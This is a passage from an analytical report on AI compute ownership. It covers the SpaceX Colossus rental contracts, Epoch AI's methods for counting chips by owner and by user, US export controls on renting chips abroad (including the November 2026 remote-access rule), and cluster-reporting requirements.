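A public record of data centres by owner would presumably list Hyperion under Laidley, a company that exists to hold property and probably has no staff at the campus. The people who manage the buildings work for Meta or its contractors, and Meta's engineers will presumably hold the administrator accounts. Blue Owl's funds and Beignet's bondholders, further up the ownership chain, know even less about what the machines are doing. A reporting duty on the owner would work only if Laidley could get the information from its tenant.

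The same record would be more useful in Ohio, because SB Energy is to operate the site it owns. Its staff could at least let an inspector into the building, but they might not know what OpenAI was running. An inspector who looked up the tenant would find Vela I Holdings, a name few people would connect with OpenAI.

The record could also stay the same after a complete change of use. If Meta left Hyperion in 2033, another company could install different chips there while the record still listed Laidley as the owner.

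## Colossus: counting chips that are rented onward

SpaceX leases some of its chips from Valor and rents computing capacity to competitors. That capacity is at Colossus, two data-centre sites near Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI (now called SpaceXAI) trains Grok. Since May 2026, Anthropic, Google and the start-up Reflection AI have each agreed to pay for part of it. By October, most of SpaceX's AI revenue came from these customers rather than from its own models, according to Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026). One company may therefore legally own a chip at Colossus while another operates it and a third uses it, and all three might count it.

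### What the customers bought

Anthropic announced on 6 May that it would use all of Colossus 1, the older site, which has over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. By June it had also agreed to rent part of Colossus 2. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put the total at about 325,000 GPUs, for which Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. After the first three months, either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice.

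The two companies have since changed those terms. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the earlier terms with Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October. Anthropic may now spend up to $120.5 billion by some point in 2029, and expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026. Neither side can give notice until an initial period ends, in January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. Depending on the exact dates, the first agreement could end in April 2027 and the second in June. *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (Infobae, 2026) found the same terms in the 10 November version of the prospectus and no report of a cancellation.

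| Customer | Capacity | Monthly payment | Runs until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June terms | About 325,000 GPUs | $1.25 billion | May 2029 |
| Anthropic, October terms | Not given | About $3.1 billion from December 2026 | 2029 |
| Google | About 110,000 GPUs | $920 million from October 2026 | June 2029 |
| Reflection AI | Not given | $150 million | End of 2029 |

The Google figures come from Asianet Newsable. Google's contract seems to have started on time, since Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* described Google as a current customer at the end of October. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) puts Reflection AI's total at $6.3 billion. Both contracts probably have an exit like Anthropic's, since SpaceX says its cloud contracts typically last three years and let either party end them on 90 days' notice.

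Because of the exit clauses, the contract totals are a poor guide to how much money the customers have committed. At their original prices, the three contracts add up to more than $80 billion. Fortune (2026) reported $14.1 billion in new cloud agreements for the second quarter, when SpaceX signed all three. Six months of full payments from the three customers would come to $13.9 billion, so the $14.1 billion may cover only an initial three months and the notice period.

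The payments don't reliably show the number of chips either. Under the June terms, Anthropic paid about $3,850 a month per GPU. At that price, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 806,000 GPUs. Google pays about $8,360 a month per GPU, presumably for newer chips. If Anthropic's extra $1.85 billion a month rents chips at Google's price, its total is only about 546,000 GPUs. Some of the increase could also be a higher price for the same machines.

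### What SpaceX can take back

SpaceX runs the sites, while Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data. The table combines the published terms with what cloud contracts usually provide.

| Power | While the contract runs | After it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the workloads | Anthropic, within SpaceX's terms | SpaceX or its next customer |
| Enter and administer | SpaceX; Anthropic may run its own software | SpaceX |
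| Switch off | SpaceX; Anthropic can stop its own jobs | SpaceX |
| Move | SpaceX, subject to any lease on the chips | The same |
| Sell | The holder of title | The same |
| Take back | SpaceX, by giving notice after the initial period | Already done |

The last power is much stronger than anything Valor or Apollo's entity has. SpaceX can end a customer's contract even if the customer has paid every bill, whereas Valor and Apollo's entity must generally leave the chips with SpaceX as long as it pays. SpaceX then needs no court order and doesn't have to move the machines, because they are already in its own data centre.

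SpaceX seems to have wanted this flexibility. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short contract term, according to Cape Fear Advisors. In June SpaceX told the US securities regulator that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for SpaceX's own models. In November, after an unconfirmed report that the contract would end by mid-2027, Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite.

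Taking the computing capacity back from Anthropic would be expensive for SpaceX. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic is the unnamed customer that provided 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, or about $5 billion (cited in Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*). SpaceX would lose that revenue and still owe rent on any chips it leases. It would have the same problem if Anthropic left, because its leases run for about five years and its customers can leave within months.

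Anthropic risks depending on a competitor. SpaceX could cut the power at once, although doing so without notice would presumably breach the contract. Anthropic could claim damages, but a payment months later would not replace the lost computing time. Anthropic is trying to rely less on ordinary cloud contracts. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* describes the company's "Anthropic Direct" strategy of leasing chips itself and placing them in data centres that other firms run for it.

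The Colossus agreements may be leases for accounting purposes, for the same reasons as CoreWeave's largest contracts. SpaceX calls them cloud services agreements, but Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, and Musk called the arrangement a 180-day lease.

### Whether Valor owns the rented chips

SpaceX does not name the legal owner of the chips that Anthropic uses. Its prospectus lists "owning the compute infrastructure" among the company's advantages but also discloses the Valor leases, so the word "owning" does not prove that SpaceX holds title.

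Apollo said that one of Valor's purchases included GB200s, which are Nvidia Blackwell chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Colossus 1 has about 200,000 older Hopper chips and only 30,000 Blackwells, so most of the chips Anthropic rents there can't be GB200s. Colossus 2 opened with 110,000 GB200s, so an overlap with Valor's purchases is more plausible there, but SpaceX has not disclosed one. The chips in the $44 billion Apollo lease are not involved yet, because that lease starts in 2027.

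### Three ways to count 100,000 chips

Suppose an SPV holds title to 100,000 identical chips and leases them all to company A. Company A runs the machines, uses 40,000 chips for its own models and rents the other 60,000 to company B.

| Party | By title | By operator | By user | All it holds or uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPV | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Company A | 0 | 100,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 |
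| Company B | 0 | 0 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 260,000 |

Each company's figure in the last column is true, but the figures add up to 2.6 times the actual number of chips. The total can also be too low if the companies use different counting rules. For example, the total is 40,000 if the SPV reports nothing because it runs no machines, company A subtracts the chips it rents out, and company B reports only the chips it owns.

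Counting chips by title helps find the capital at risk. The SPV's investors have money in all 100,000 chips and may lose it if company A stops paying and the chips have become cheap. An analyst would still need to read the contracts, because a guarantor or company A itself may bear most of the risk.

A government that needed to shut the cluster down would want the chips counted by operator. Company A can stop all 100,000 chips, including those company B is using. Company B can stop only its own jobs, and the SPV may have no technical way to stop any of the chips.

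The count by user is the best guide to who can train a large model. By that count, company B has 60,000 chips and company A has 40,000. The count by operator would overstate company A's present capacity by a factor of 2.5 and give company B none. The user count is still only an upper limit for a single training run, because the chips may be in separate clusters or busy serving customers.

Notice periods complicate the count. If company A can end company B's contract on 90 days' notice, it could have all 100,000 chips within three months. A regulator that wanted to know what company A could train next year would need the notice period as well as today's user count.

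### How Epoch AI assigns chips to owners

The research group Epoch AI publishes estimates of AI chips by owner and by user. It started with owners in April 2026, when *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) presented figures for the largest US cloud companies, Chinese customers and a single frontier AI developer, xAI.

Epoch AI first estimates how many chips each supplier has sold, mostly from the suppliers' reported revenue. It then divides the chips among owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. To add up different types of chip, it converts them into H100-equivalents by comparing how many 8-bit operations each can perform per second at its peak. A Google TPUv7 chip, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and publishes the median and the range from the 5th to the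 95th percentile.

By the end of 2025, suppliers had sold chips equal to roughly 20 million H100s. Google owned about five million of these and Meta about 2.3 million. These estimates include chips that were still in transit or waiting for installation.

In its *FAQ*, Epoch AI explains that it uses "owner" to describe which companies control AI compute and applies no strict legal or financial test. If an SPV or joint venture holds part of an AI company's hardware, Epoch AI may still credit all of it to the AI company. It names some of xAI's data centres as an example, and plans to treat Meta's Hyperion the same way. But when an AI company rents chips from a cloud provider, Epoch AI credits them to the provider.

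Under these rules, company A in the example would "own" all 100,000 chips, and the SPV and company B would own none. Epoch AI's owner count is therefore closer to a count by operator than by title. That suits its purpose of tracking strategic control, and Epoch AI warns against using the figures to work out companies' financial assets.

This explains why xAI appeared as an owner although it leased some chips from Valor's fund. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only major stand-alone AI developer that owned, in Epoch AI's broad sense, most of the compute it used. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of theirs from cloud companies. Epoch AI's method is also unlikely to identify Valor, because for Colossus it uses the capacity operating at the site instead of sales records, and a count of working machines doesn't show who holds title to them.

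Anthropic's newer deals are harder to fit into this scheme. If Epoch AI treats the TPU leases as it treated xAI's, Anthropic will be counted as owning the TPUs it leases from an SPV, while SpaceX will still be counted as owning the Nvidia chips that Anthropic rents at Colossus. In both cases, Anthropic chooses the workloads and another firm probably does the physical work. Anthropic's hold on the TPUs is more secure, because neither side can cancel those leases unless the other defaults. That is a reasonable basis for the distinction, but it means that the number of chips a developer "owns" depends on the type of contract, which affects comparisons between developers.

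### How Epoch AI estimates use

On 9 September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* added estimates of chip use by five leading developers at the end of 2025. "Use" means the capacity available to a developer for research, training and serving its models, even if some of the chips are idle.

| Developer | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
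| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own figure for power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | An estimated share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A leaked OpenAI memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | An estimated share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Known capacity at Colossus |

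The estimate for OpenAI starts from the 1.9 gigawatts of capacity the company disclosed having at the end of 2025. Epoch AI divides that power among the types of chip Nvidia was selling at the time, allowing for a delay between sale and installation. It also allows for a 10% chance that the figure includes cooling and other overheads. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the main estimate.

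The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI multiplies a median of 1,377 megawatts by 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt to get 1.19 million H100-equivalents. But OpenAI competes with Anthropic and has an interest in how investors see it. OpenAI's memo also puts Anthropic's capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, although Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the gap. Epoch AI therefore uses a wide range for Anthropic's power capacity.

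For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI has to work from the owner count. It starts with the 4.98 million H100-equivalents that Google owned, assumes that 69% were running, and assigns 46% of those to DeepMind, which gives 1.58 million. Google has said that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business, but that business includes DeepMind's Gemini models as well as outside customers. Epoch AI acknowledges that the 46% share involves a lot of guesswork.

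Even the user's identity can be uncertain. Amazon and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through their cloud services. Epoch AI counts the chips that run Claude there as Anthropic's, because Anthropic pays for them, but leaves out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models. It estimates that such choices may change a developer's total by 10% to 25%.

### What is left for SpaceXAI

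At the end of 2025, the operator of Colossus was also its main user, but that was no longer true by mid-2026. Epoch AI estimated the two sites' capacity at about 1.4 million H100-equivalents and subtracted Colossus 1, which left SpaceXAI with around 1.1 million.

That is probably too high. Anthropic has 325,000 GPUs under the June terms, about 95,000 more than Colossus 1 contains, so the extra GPUs must be at Colossus 2. If those are Blackwells, which count as about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, subtracting them removes another 240,000 H100-equivalents and leaves SpaceXAI with just under 900,000. Subtracting Google's chips, which Epoch AI puts at about 280,000 H100-equivalents, would leave roughly 600,000. SpaceX has added machines since then, but Anthropic and Reflection AI have also taken capacity that this calculation omits.

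SpaceX's own count does not show any of this. Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3* gives the company's computing capacity as 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September, up from 1.4 gigawatts three months earlier. The figure is useful for estimating how much SpaceX could switch off, but anyone who used it to judge Grok's training capacity would credit SpaceXAI with machines that were running Claude.

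A takeover can also change the user count without changing the machines. The software company Cursor trained its Composer model at Colossus 2 under an April 2026 compute agreement, according to *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. SpaceX later bought Cursor, and Epoch AI says it will probably combine Cursor's compute with SpaceXAI's.

### The leading developers' share of world compute

In May 2026, before publishing its user explorer, Epoch AI made a more tentative estimate of how much of the world's AI compute the leading developers use. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share at 10% to 15% at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20%, and all five leading developers less than half. Much of the rest goes to smaller developers, open-weight models, and other systems, such as those that choose which advertisements and social media posts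 people see.

The five developers' share depends on how many of the chips sold were already running. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide. The September medians for the five developers add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of that. If installation takes six months, the world total falls to about 12 million. Fewer of Google's and Meta's chips would also have been running, so the five developers' total would fall to roughly 5.6 million, or 47%.

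These shares are a year old and have probably risen. OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two largest developers start with 20% of world compute, keep growing at that relative pace, and double their share in two and a half years. Counting chips by owner could largely hide this change if the developers kept renting from cloud companies, because the chips would still be listed under Amazon, Microsoft, Google or SpaceX.

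## Export controls and chips rented abroad

Anthropic rents chips at Colossus entirely inside the United States. When a Chinese internet company rents Nvidia chips in Thailand, US officials have to decide whether the company is receiving an export or only buying a service. For most of the past two decades, they treated such companies as customers. Since 19 November 2026, a rule has required a licence for large rentals of this kind. The duty to obtain one can fall on a firm that holds the hardware but had no part in exporting it.

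### What US export law attaches to

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which apply to goods, software and technology. According to Mondaq's *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway* (2024), an export takes an item out of the United States, and a re-export takes it from one foreign country to another. The regulations also cover an in-country transfer, which BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines as "a change in end use or end user" within one foreign country, so a chip can be transferred without being moved.

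Whether any of these events needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the end user and the end use. Legal title is not part of the definition of a transfer, so a sale of leased chips from one fund to another does not seem to be an in-country transfer if the same company keeps using them for the same purpose.

Since November 2023, BIS has also considered who owns the end user. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a company anywhere in the world if that company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. The rule therefore covers a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company, even if the subsidiary has its own staff and buildings in Malaysia.

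### Why renting was not an export

A company that rents chips sends data over a network and gets results back. In 2009 BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity in this way was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the customer. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent the same chip in another country.

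The disagreement is about who the end user is. An operator holds and administers the machines and can switch them off, so it is reasonable to call the operator the end user and the rental a service. But the customer chooses the workloads, and the United States restricts AI chips because of what people can compute with them. If the customer is the end user, renting the chips to each new customer could amount to a transfer.

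BIS (2025) moved some way towards the second view in a May 2025 policy statement. It warned that a licence may be necessary if a cloud provider will use chips, including ones it already has, to train AI models for restricted companies. The warning applied only where someone knew that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, so it would not normally cover a shopping assistant trained for a Chinese retailer. In mid-2026 Mondaq still said that US controls generally did not restrict cloud computing.

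### The tests tried since 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, with different terms for three groups of countries. A company in an allied country could generally buy without limit unless its ultimate parent was in a restricted country, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025).

The rule also revised a programme for approving data centres in advance. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that BIS split this programme in two partly because different firms may own the building, own the chips, guard the site, secure the software and use the computing power. Few other rules on AI hardware acknowledge this division of roles so directly.

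BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but it did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026. Because BIS had moved part of the 2023 headquarters test into the Diffusion Rule, the delay left exporters unsure whether the test still applied. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that Chinese companies' subsidiaries in places like Malaysia may have received the most advanced chips for almost a year. It is unclear how many they got. On 31 May 2026 BIS stated that the test had remained in force, but it let legitimate data-centre operators keep using the chips they had.

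Meanwhile, Congress was working on its own measures. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS extend export controls to remote use that could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would not itself ban any rental. The Chip Security Act is meant to curb smuggling, partly through location tracking. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more oversight of chip exports, and the White House has added provisions on Chinese access through overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

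| Measure | What it tests or would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters test, November 2023 | Location of the recipient's or its ultimate parent's headquarters | In force |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Country group and headquarters | Never enforced; formally rescinded in November 2026 |
| Policy statement, May 2025 | Knowledge of a military-intelligence or mass-destruction use | Guidance on existing controls |
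| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Computing power supplied to restricted companies | In force since 19 November; open for comment until 19 January 2027 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let BIS control remote use | Passed the House in January 2026; still not through the Senate in mid-November |
| Chip Security Act | Act against chip smuggling | Cleared for the final defence bill; not yet law |
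| AI Overwatch Act | Increase Congress's oversight of chip exports | Cleared for the final defence bill; not yet law |

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed on 3 December to include the last two in the annual defence bill. That made them much more likely to pass, because Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

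### How the November 2026 rule works

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives restricted companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). To calculate a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. It takes 758 H100s or five of Nvidia's GB200 racks to exceed the threshold, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

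That is a small cluster by current standards. Under the June terms, Anthropic rented more than 400 times as many GPUs at Colossus. The Diffusion Rule would have let a supplier ship a single customer about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.

Splitting the machines between sites does not avoid the threshold if the sites share their work as one system. The rule also covers indirect use, for example when a Singapore company rents the chips and trains a model for a Chinese company. It exempts systems that only recommend products or content, but the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS.

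Law firms differ on how to total customers' computing power. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data centres to track computing power for each customer group. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a total for all restricted companies that a data centre serves. Two unrelated Chinese companies renting 500 H100s each would individually stay below 12 million TPP but together use 15.8 million.

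BIS now also interprets the 2023 headquarters test as covering remote customers. In its view, chips are "for" a restricted company if that company is the exclusive or primary user of a data centre, with more than 50% of the computing power. The table applies both tests to one Chinese customer renting H100s.

| H100s in the data centre | Rented to the customer | TPP | Over 12 million? | Over 50%? |
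|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 700 | 11.1 million | No | No |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 15.8 million | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 600 | 9.5 million | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 95 million | Yes | Yes |

Using both tests makes sense, because the percentage test alone would allow a very large data centre to rent thousands of chips to a Chinese customer, and a fixed threshold alone would miss a small data centre that exists mainly to serve such a customer. But National Law Review objects that BIS presents the percentage test as having been the law since 2023, when many companies believed that such rentals were legal. BIS is encouraging companies that may have broken the rule to come forward.

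Nvidia has indicated that its own policy is not to sell to customers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report cited in Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers over China's access*. This policy would still allow it to supply the second data centre in the table, but the rental would need a licence.

### Who must apply for the licence

When a supplier first ships chips to a data centre, it must check whom the data centre serves. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

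When a data centre later takes on a restricted customer, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer, even though the chips stay where they are. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that the "owner, operator, or other party making the transfer" must get permission. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) puts this requirement on the party that uses or transfers the chips for the restricted purpose. WilmerHale says that it applies more broadly, to anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware.

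If one firm owns and operates the chips, all of these descriptions fit that firm. Under a lease, the lessee or its operator normally signs up the customers, so whichever does so is the natural applicant. The lessor does not make the transfer in any ordinary sense, but the words "owner" and "responsible for" still expose it to some risk.

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because an in-country transfer takes place in a foreign country. A Chinese company could rent 1,000 H100s in Texas without triggering the rule, but a US company that rented out the same chips in Japan would need a licence.

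### Documented rentals in Thailand and Japan

Some of the clearest public examples come from reporting on loans. In September 2026, GMI Cloud, an AI cloud company, was seeking to borrow $300 million to buy chips for its data centre in Thailand. People familiar with the plan told the Bloomberg reporters Chuang and Liu that the Chinese technology company Tencent would be the end user. GMI would buy the chips and run the data centre, its lenders would probably take a security interest, and Tencent would choose the workloads.

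Before November, the main legal question would have been whether GMI itself was a restricted company. Now the share of the chips that Tencent uses also matters. Five GB200 racks are enough to exceed the threshold, and the loan would buy more than five unless each rack cost at least $60 million. If Tencent uses most of the chips, GMI will almost certainly need a licence.

BIS now also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil, whoever the customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion to prohibited users higher there. The requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Even then, the limit on serving restricted companies applies.

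In Japan, PaleBlueDot AI bought chips for a project that was set to sell computing capacity to the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg in December 2025. JPMorgan Chase arranged a credit facility for PaleBlueDot. Japan is not one of the five countries, so the result depends mainly on how much capacity Xiaohongshu uses and for what purpose. The exemption for recommendation systems may apply if Xiaohongshu uses the chips only to rank posts, but it does not apply if the company uses them for a chatbot.

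If the rental was already running above the threshold on 19 November, PaleBlueDot has until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Katten warns that BIS's introduction to the rule appears to require a licence after 90 days even for recommendation systems, which contradicts the exemption.

Neither report accuses the companies of breaking the law. The allegations about other companies are more serious but less detailed. The US government has alleged that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, used Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore, became a political issue in November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a report that US officials wanted to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies.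 Eastland mentions an export-control investigation into a Singapore company, apparently Megaspeed. An investigation is not a finding of guilt, and these accounts don't establish who used which chips.

The evidence on ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is older and based on analysts' estimates. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, from January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that ByteDance was a leading customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies. He also said that Malaysia had been adding roughly three gigawatts of data-centre capacity, and attributed much of it to ByteDance and other Chinese companies. ByteDance could have been renting from US companies, leasing whole buildings or running its own sites, and export law treats these arrangements differently. Malaysia now plans to require data centres to disclose their GPU imports, which would help to distinguish between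 them.

### What a lease adds

Suppose an SPV buys 5,000 H100s and leases them to an operator in Malaysia. The supplier ships the chips on the SPV's order but needs information about the operator's customers, which the SPV does not have. The supplier may also ask for an end-user certificate, in which a buyer declares who will use the goods and for what. The operator is the best party to sign that declaration because it knows the customers. The SPV can reliably state only that it will own the chips and has leased them to the operator.

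A supplier that ships without a licence must also warn the recipient that a later change of customers may require one. If the warning goes only to the SPV, the people who sign up customers may never see it. The lease therefore needs to require the SPV to pass the warning on and the operator to follow it.

Later events can require a licence too. In the table, the chips start in a foreign data centre and no restricted company uses them.

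| Event | Likely treatment under US export law |
|---|---|
| The SPV sells its title and the lessee stays | No in-country transfer if the end user and use stay the same |
| The lessee rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company | In-country transfer that needs a licence, even though no chip moves |
| The lease ends and a new lessee in the same country takes the chips | In-country transfer; a licence depends on the country, the new lessee and its customers |
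| The lessor sends the chips to another foreign country | Re-export; the destination's rules also apply |
| A lender sells the chips after a default | In-country transfer or re-export, depending on where the buyer will use them |

Even if a lender has the usual remedies, export controls may prevent it from selling the chips to the highest bidder. If the chips are in Malaysia, a local buyer may need a licence even if none of its customers are Chinese. A buyer with a parent in China would face a presumption of denial for the most advanced chips. These limits reduce the number of possible buyers, which usually lowers the price. Selling the shares in the company that owns the chips, as CoreWeave's lenders could, may not solve the problem, because the company's new parent might be headquartered in a restricted country.

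Lenders and lessors also have their own duties. General Prohibition Ten of the EAR bars anyone from financing, selling, storing, moving or servicing an item if they know that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur (Code of Federal Regulations (2010)). It applies regardless of where the person is located, according to Mondaq's *New BIS Guidance Recommends That Financial Institutions Implement Export Control Due Diligence* (2024). BIS's October 2024 guidance seems to be the first in which it formally indicated that banks themselves could face enforcement for breaking export controls, according to Paul Weiss' *Commerce's BIS Issues Guidance to Financial Institutions on Export Control Compliance* (2024).

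"Knowledge" includes awareness that a violation is highly probable, so a lessor cannot safely ignore warning signs. If it learns that its lessee is serving a large Chinese customer without a licence, further financing could be a violation. The same prohibition covers removing, storing and selling the chips, so a lender might have to ask BIS for permission before repossessing them.

Katten recommends that contracts ban restricted uses and include rights to audit, suspend and terminate. It also advises lenders to treat some export-control breaches as defaults. These terms would give a lessor more say over the workloads than the published terms of SpaceX's or Anthropic's leases do. The lessor still could not choose the users, but it could reject some and demand records about the others. An SPV without technical staff would have to pay someone to check those records.

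If BIS refuses a licence for the lessee's largest customer, the lessee would normally still have to pay the rent under a hell-or-high-water clause.

### Banks lend more for chips in Asia

These questions are becoming more common as banks move into a market that private credit funds used to dominate. Chuang and Liu report that banks played key roles in about $3.8 billion of recent GPU loans to GMI Cloud, PaleBlueDot and Zankore, an Indonesian data-centre operator. Zankore borrowed $3.1 billion of this and is seeking another $6 billion. Many such loans follow CoreWeave's model, in which the borrower pledges its customer contracts and the chips as security.

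Large Chinese technology companies are attractive customers for these borrowers because they have good credit and can bring in Chinese banks. But a loan that relies on their payments now also depends on a BIS licence. If BIS refuses the licence, the borrower loses the revenue, and the chips may also be harder for the lender to sell. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) advises lenders to study how much a project relies on particular customers and licences, and to keep checking as customers change.

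Nvidia reduces this risk in some deals. In connection with loans that GMI and Zankore completed in September 2026, it agreed to buy any computing capacity they could not sell. If that promise also applies when BIS blocks a customer, Nvidia would bear part of the cost of the export rules. Lenders would need to check the contract, because it might exclude losses from a breach of those rules.

### Should governments control remote access?

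Supporters of controlling rentals argue that banning a company from buying chips achieves little if it can rent them. When senators introduced their version of the Remote Access Security Act, one of them, Ron Wyden, said that foreign countries should not be able to get around export bans by using servers over the internet (Senator McCormick's office, 2025). This argument is persuasive if the aim is to limit who can train advanced models, because a developer needs to use a cluster for a few months but doesn't need to own it.

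A provider that rents chips to a Chinese company can cut off its access, whereas nobody outside China can easily switch off chips in the company's own building. This is an advantage of renting over buying, but it depends on the provider noticing a problem in time. Once a customer has trained a model and copied the weights, ending the rental does not take the model back. The provider may also not want to look closely, because it earns money from the customer.

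Another objection is the cost to legitimate business. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* points out that cloud companies have built their compliance systems over nearly twenty years on the assumption that selling computing power is not an export. They must now investigate their customers' owners and sometimes their customers' customers. For a rental of hundreds of GPUs, checking the direct customer seems reasonable, since the provider already negotiates a contract with that customer and assesses its credit. Tracing indirect use is much harder, because a customer may not want to reveal whom it trains models for.

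BIS may also lack the authority for parts of the rule. WilmerHale notes that BIS pushed for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. BIS can argue that it is still controlling chips rather than services, since its definition of a transfer already includes a change in end use. That argument is stronger for new shipments to a data centre with known Chinese customers than for chips installed years ago. A court would have to decide whether a new remote customer changes the chip's end use or only buys a service from the operator.

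Congress could settle the matter by passing the Remote Access Security Act. IAPS, a US think tank, supports the bill in its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* but considers the Senate's definition of cloud infrastructure services too narrow. The overseas data-centre provisions in the AI Overwatch Act might also help, depending on their final wording.

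## Rules that require large computing clusters to be reported

The export rule of November 2026 does not cover data centres in the United States, where SpaceX, Anthropic and Meta keep the hardware described so far. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect reports on the largest clusters from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed one. President Donald Trump revoked the order before the department had finished its rule, so nobody settled which party to a lease would have had to report. The main AI laws passed since then impose duties on whoever trains a model, while the European Union collects data from data centre operators.

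### The order of October 2023

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023), required two kinds of reports. Developers of the most capable models had to describe their training plans, security measures and safety tests. Any company, individual or other organization that might "acquire, develop, or possess" a large cluster had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

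Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, a cluster had to be reported if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined theoretical peak of at least 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. Reaching that peak takes about 50,500 H100s using 8-bit operations or 101,000 using 16-bit operations, and the order did not specify which to use. Colossus 1 is above both figures, and both are far above the limit in the 2026 export rule.

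The reporting threshold for models was 10²⁶ training operations. A cluster just large enough to require reporting could perform that many in a million seconds, or about 12 days, at its theoretical peak, and in about a month at a more realistic 40% of peak. The government could therefore have used cluster reports to identify who was able to train a reportable model before anyone started training one.

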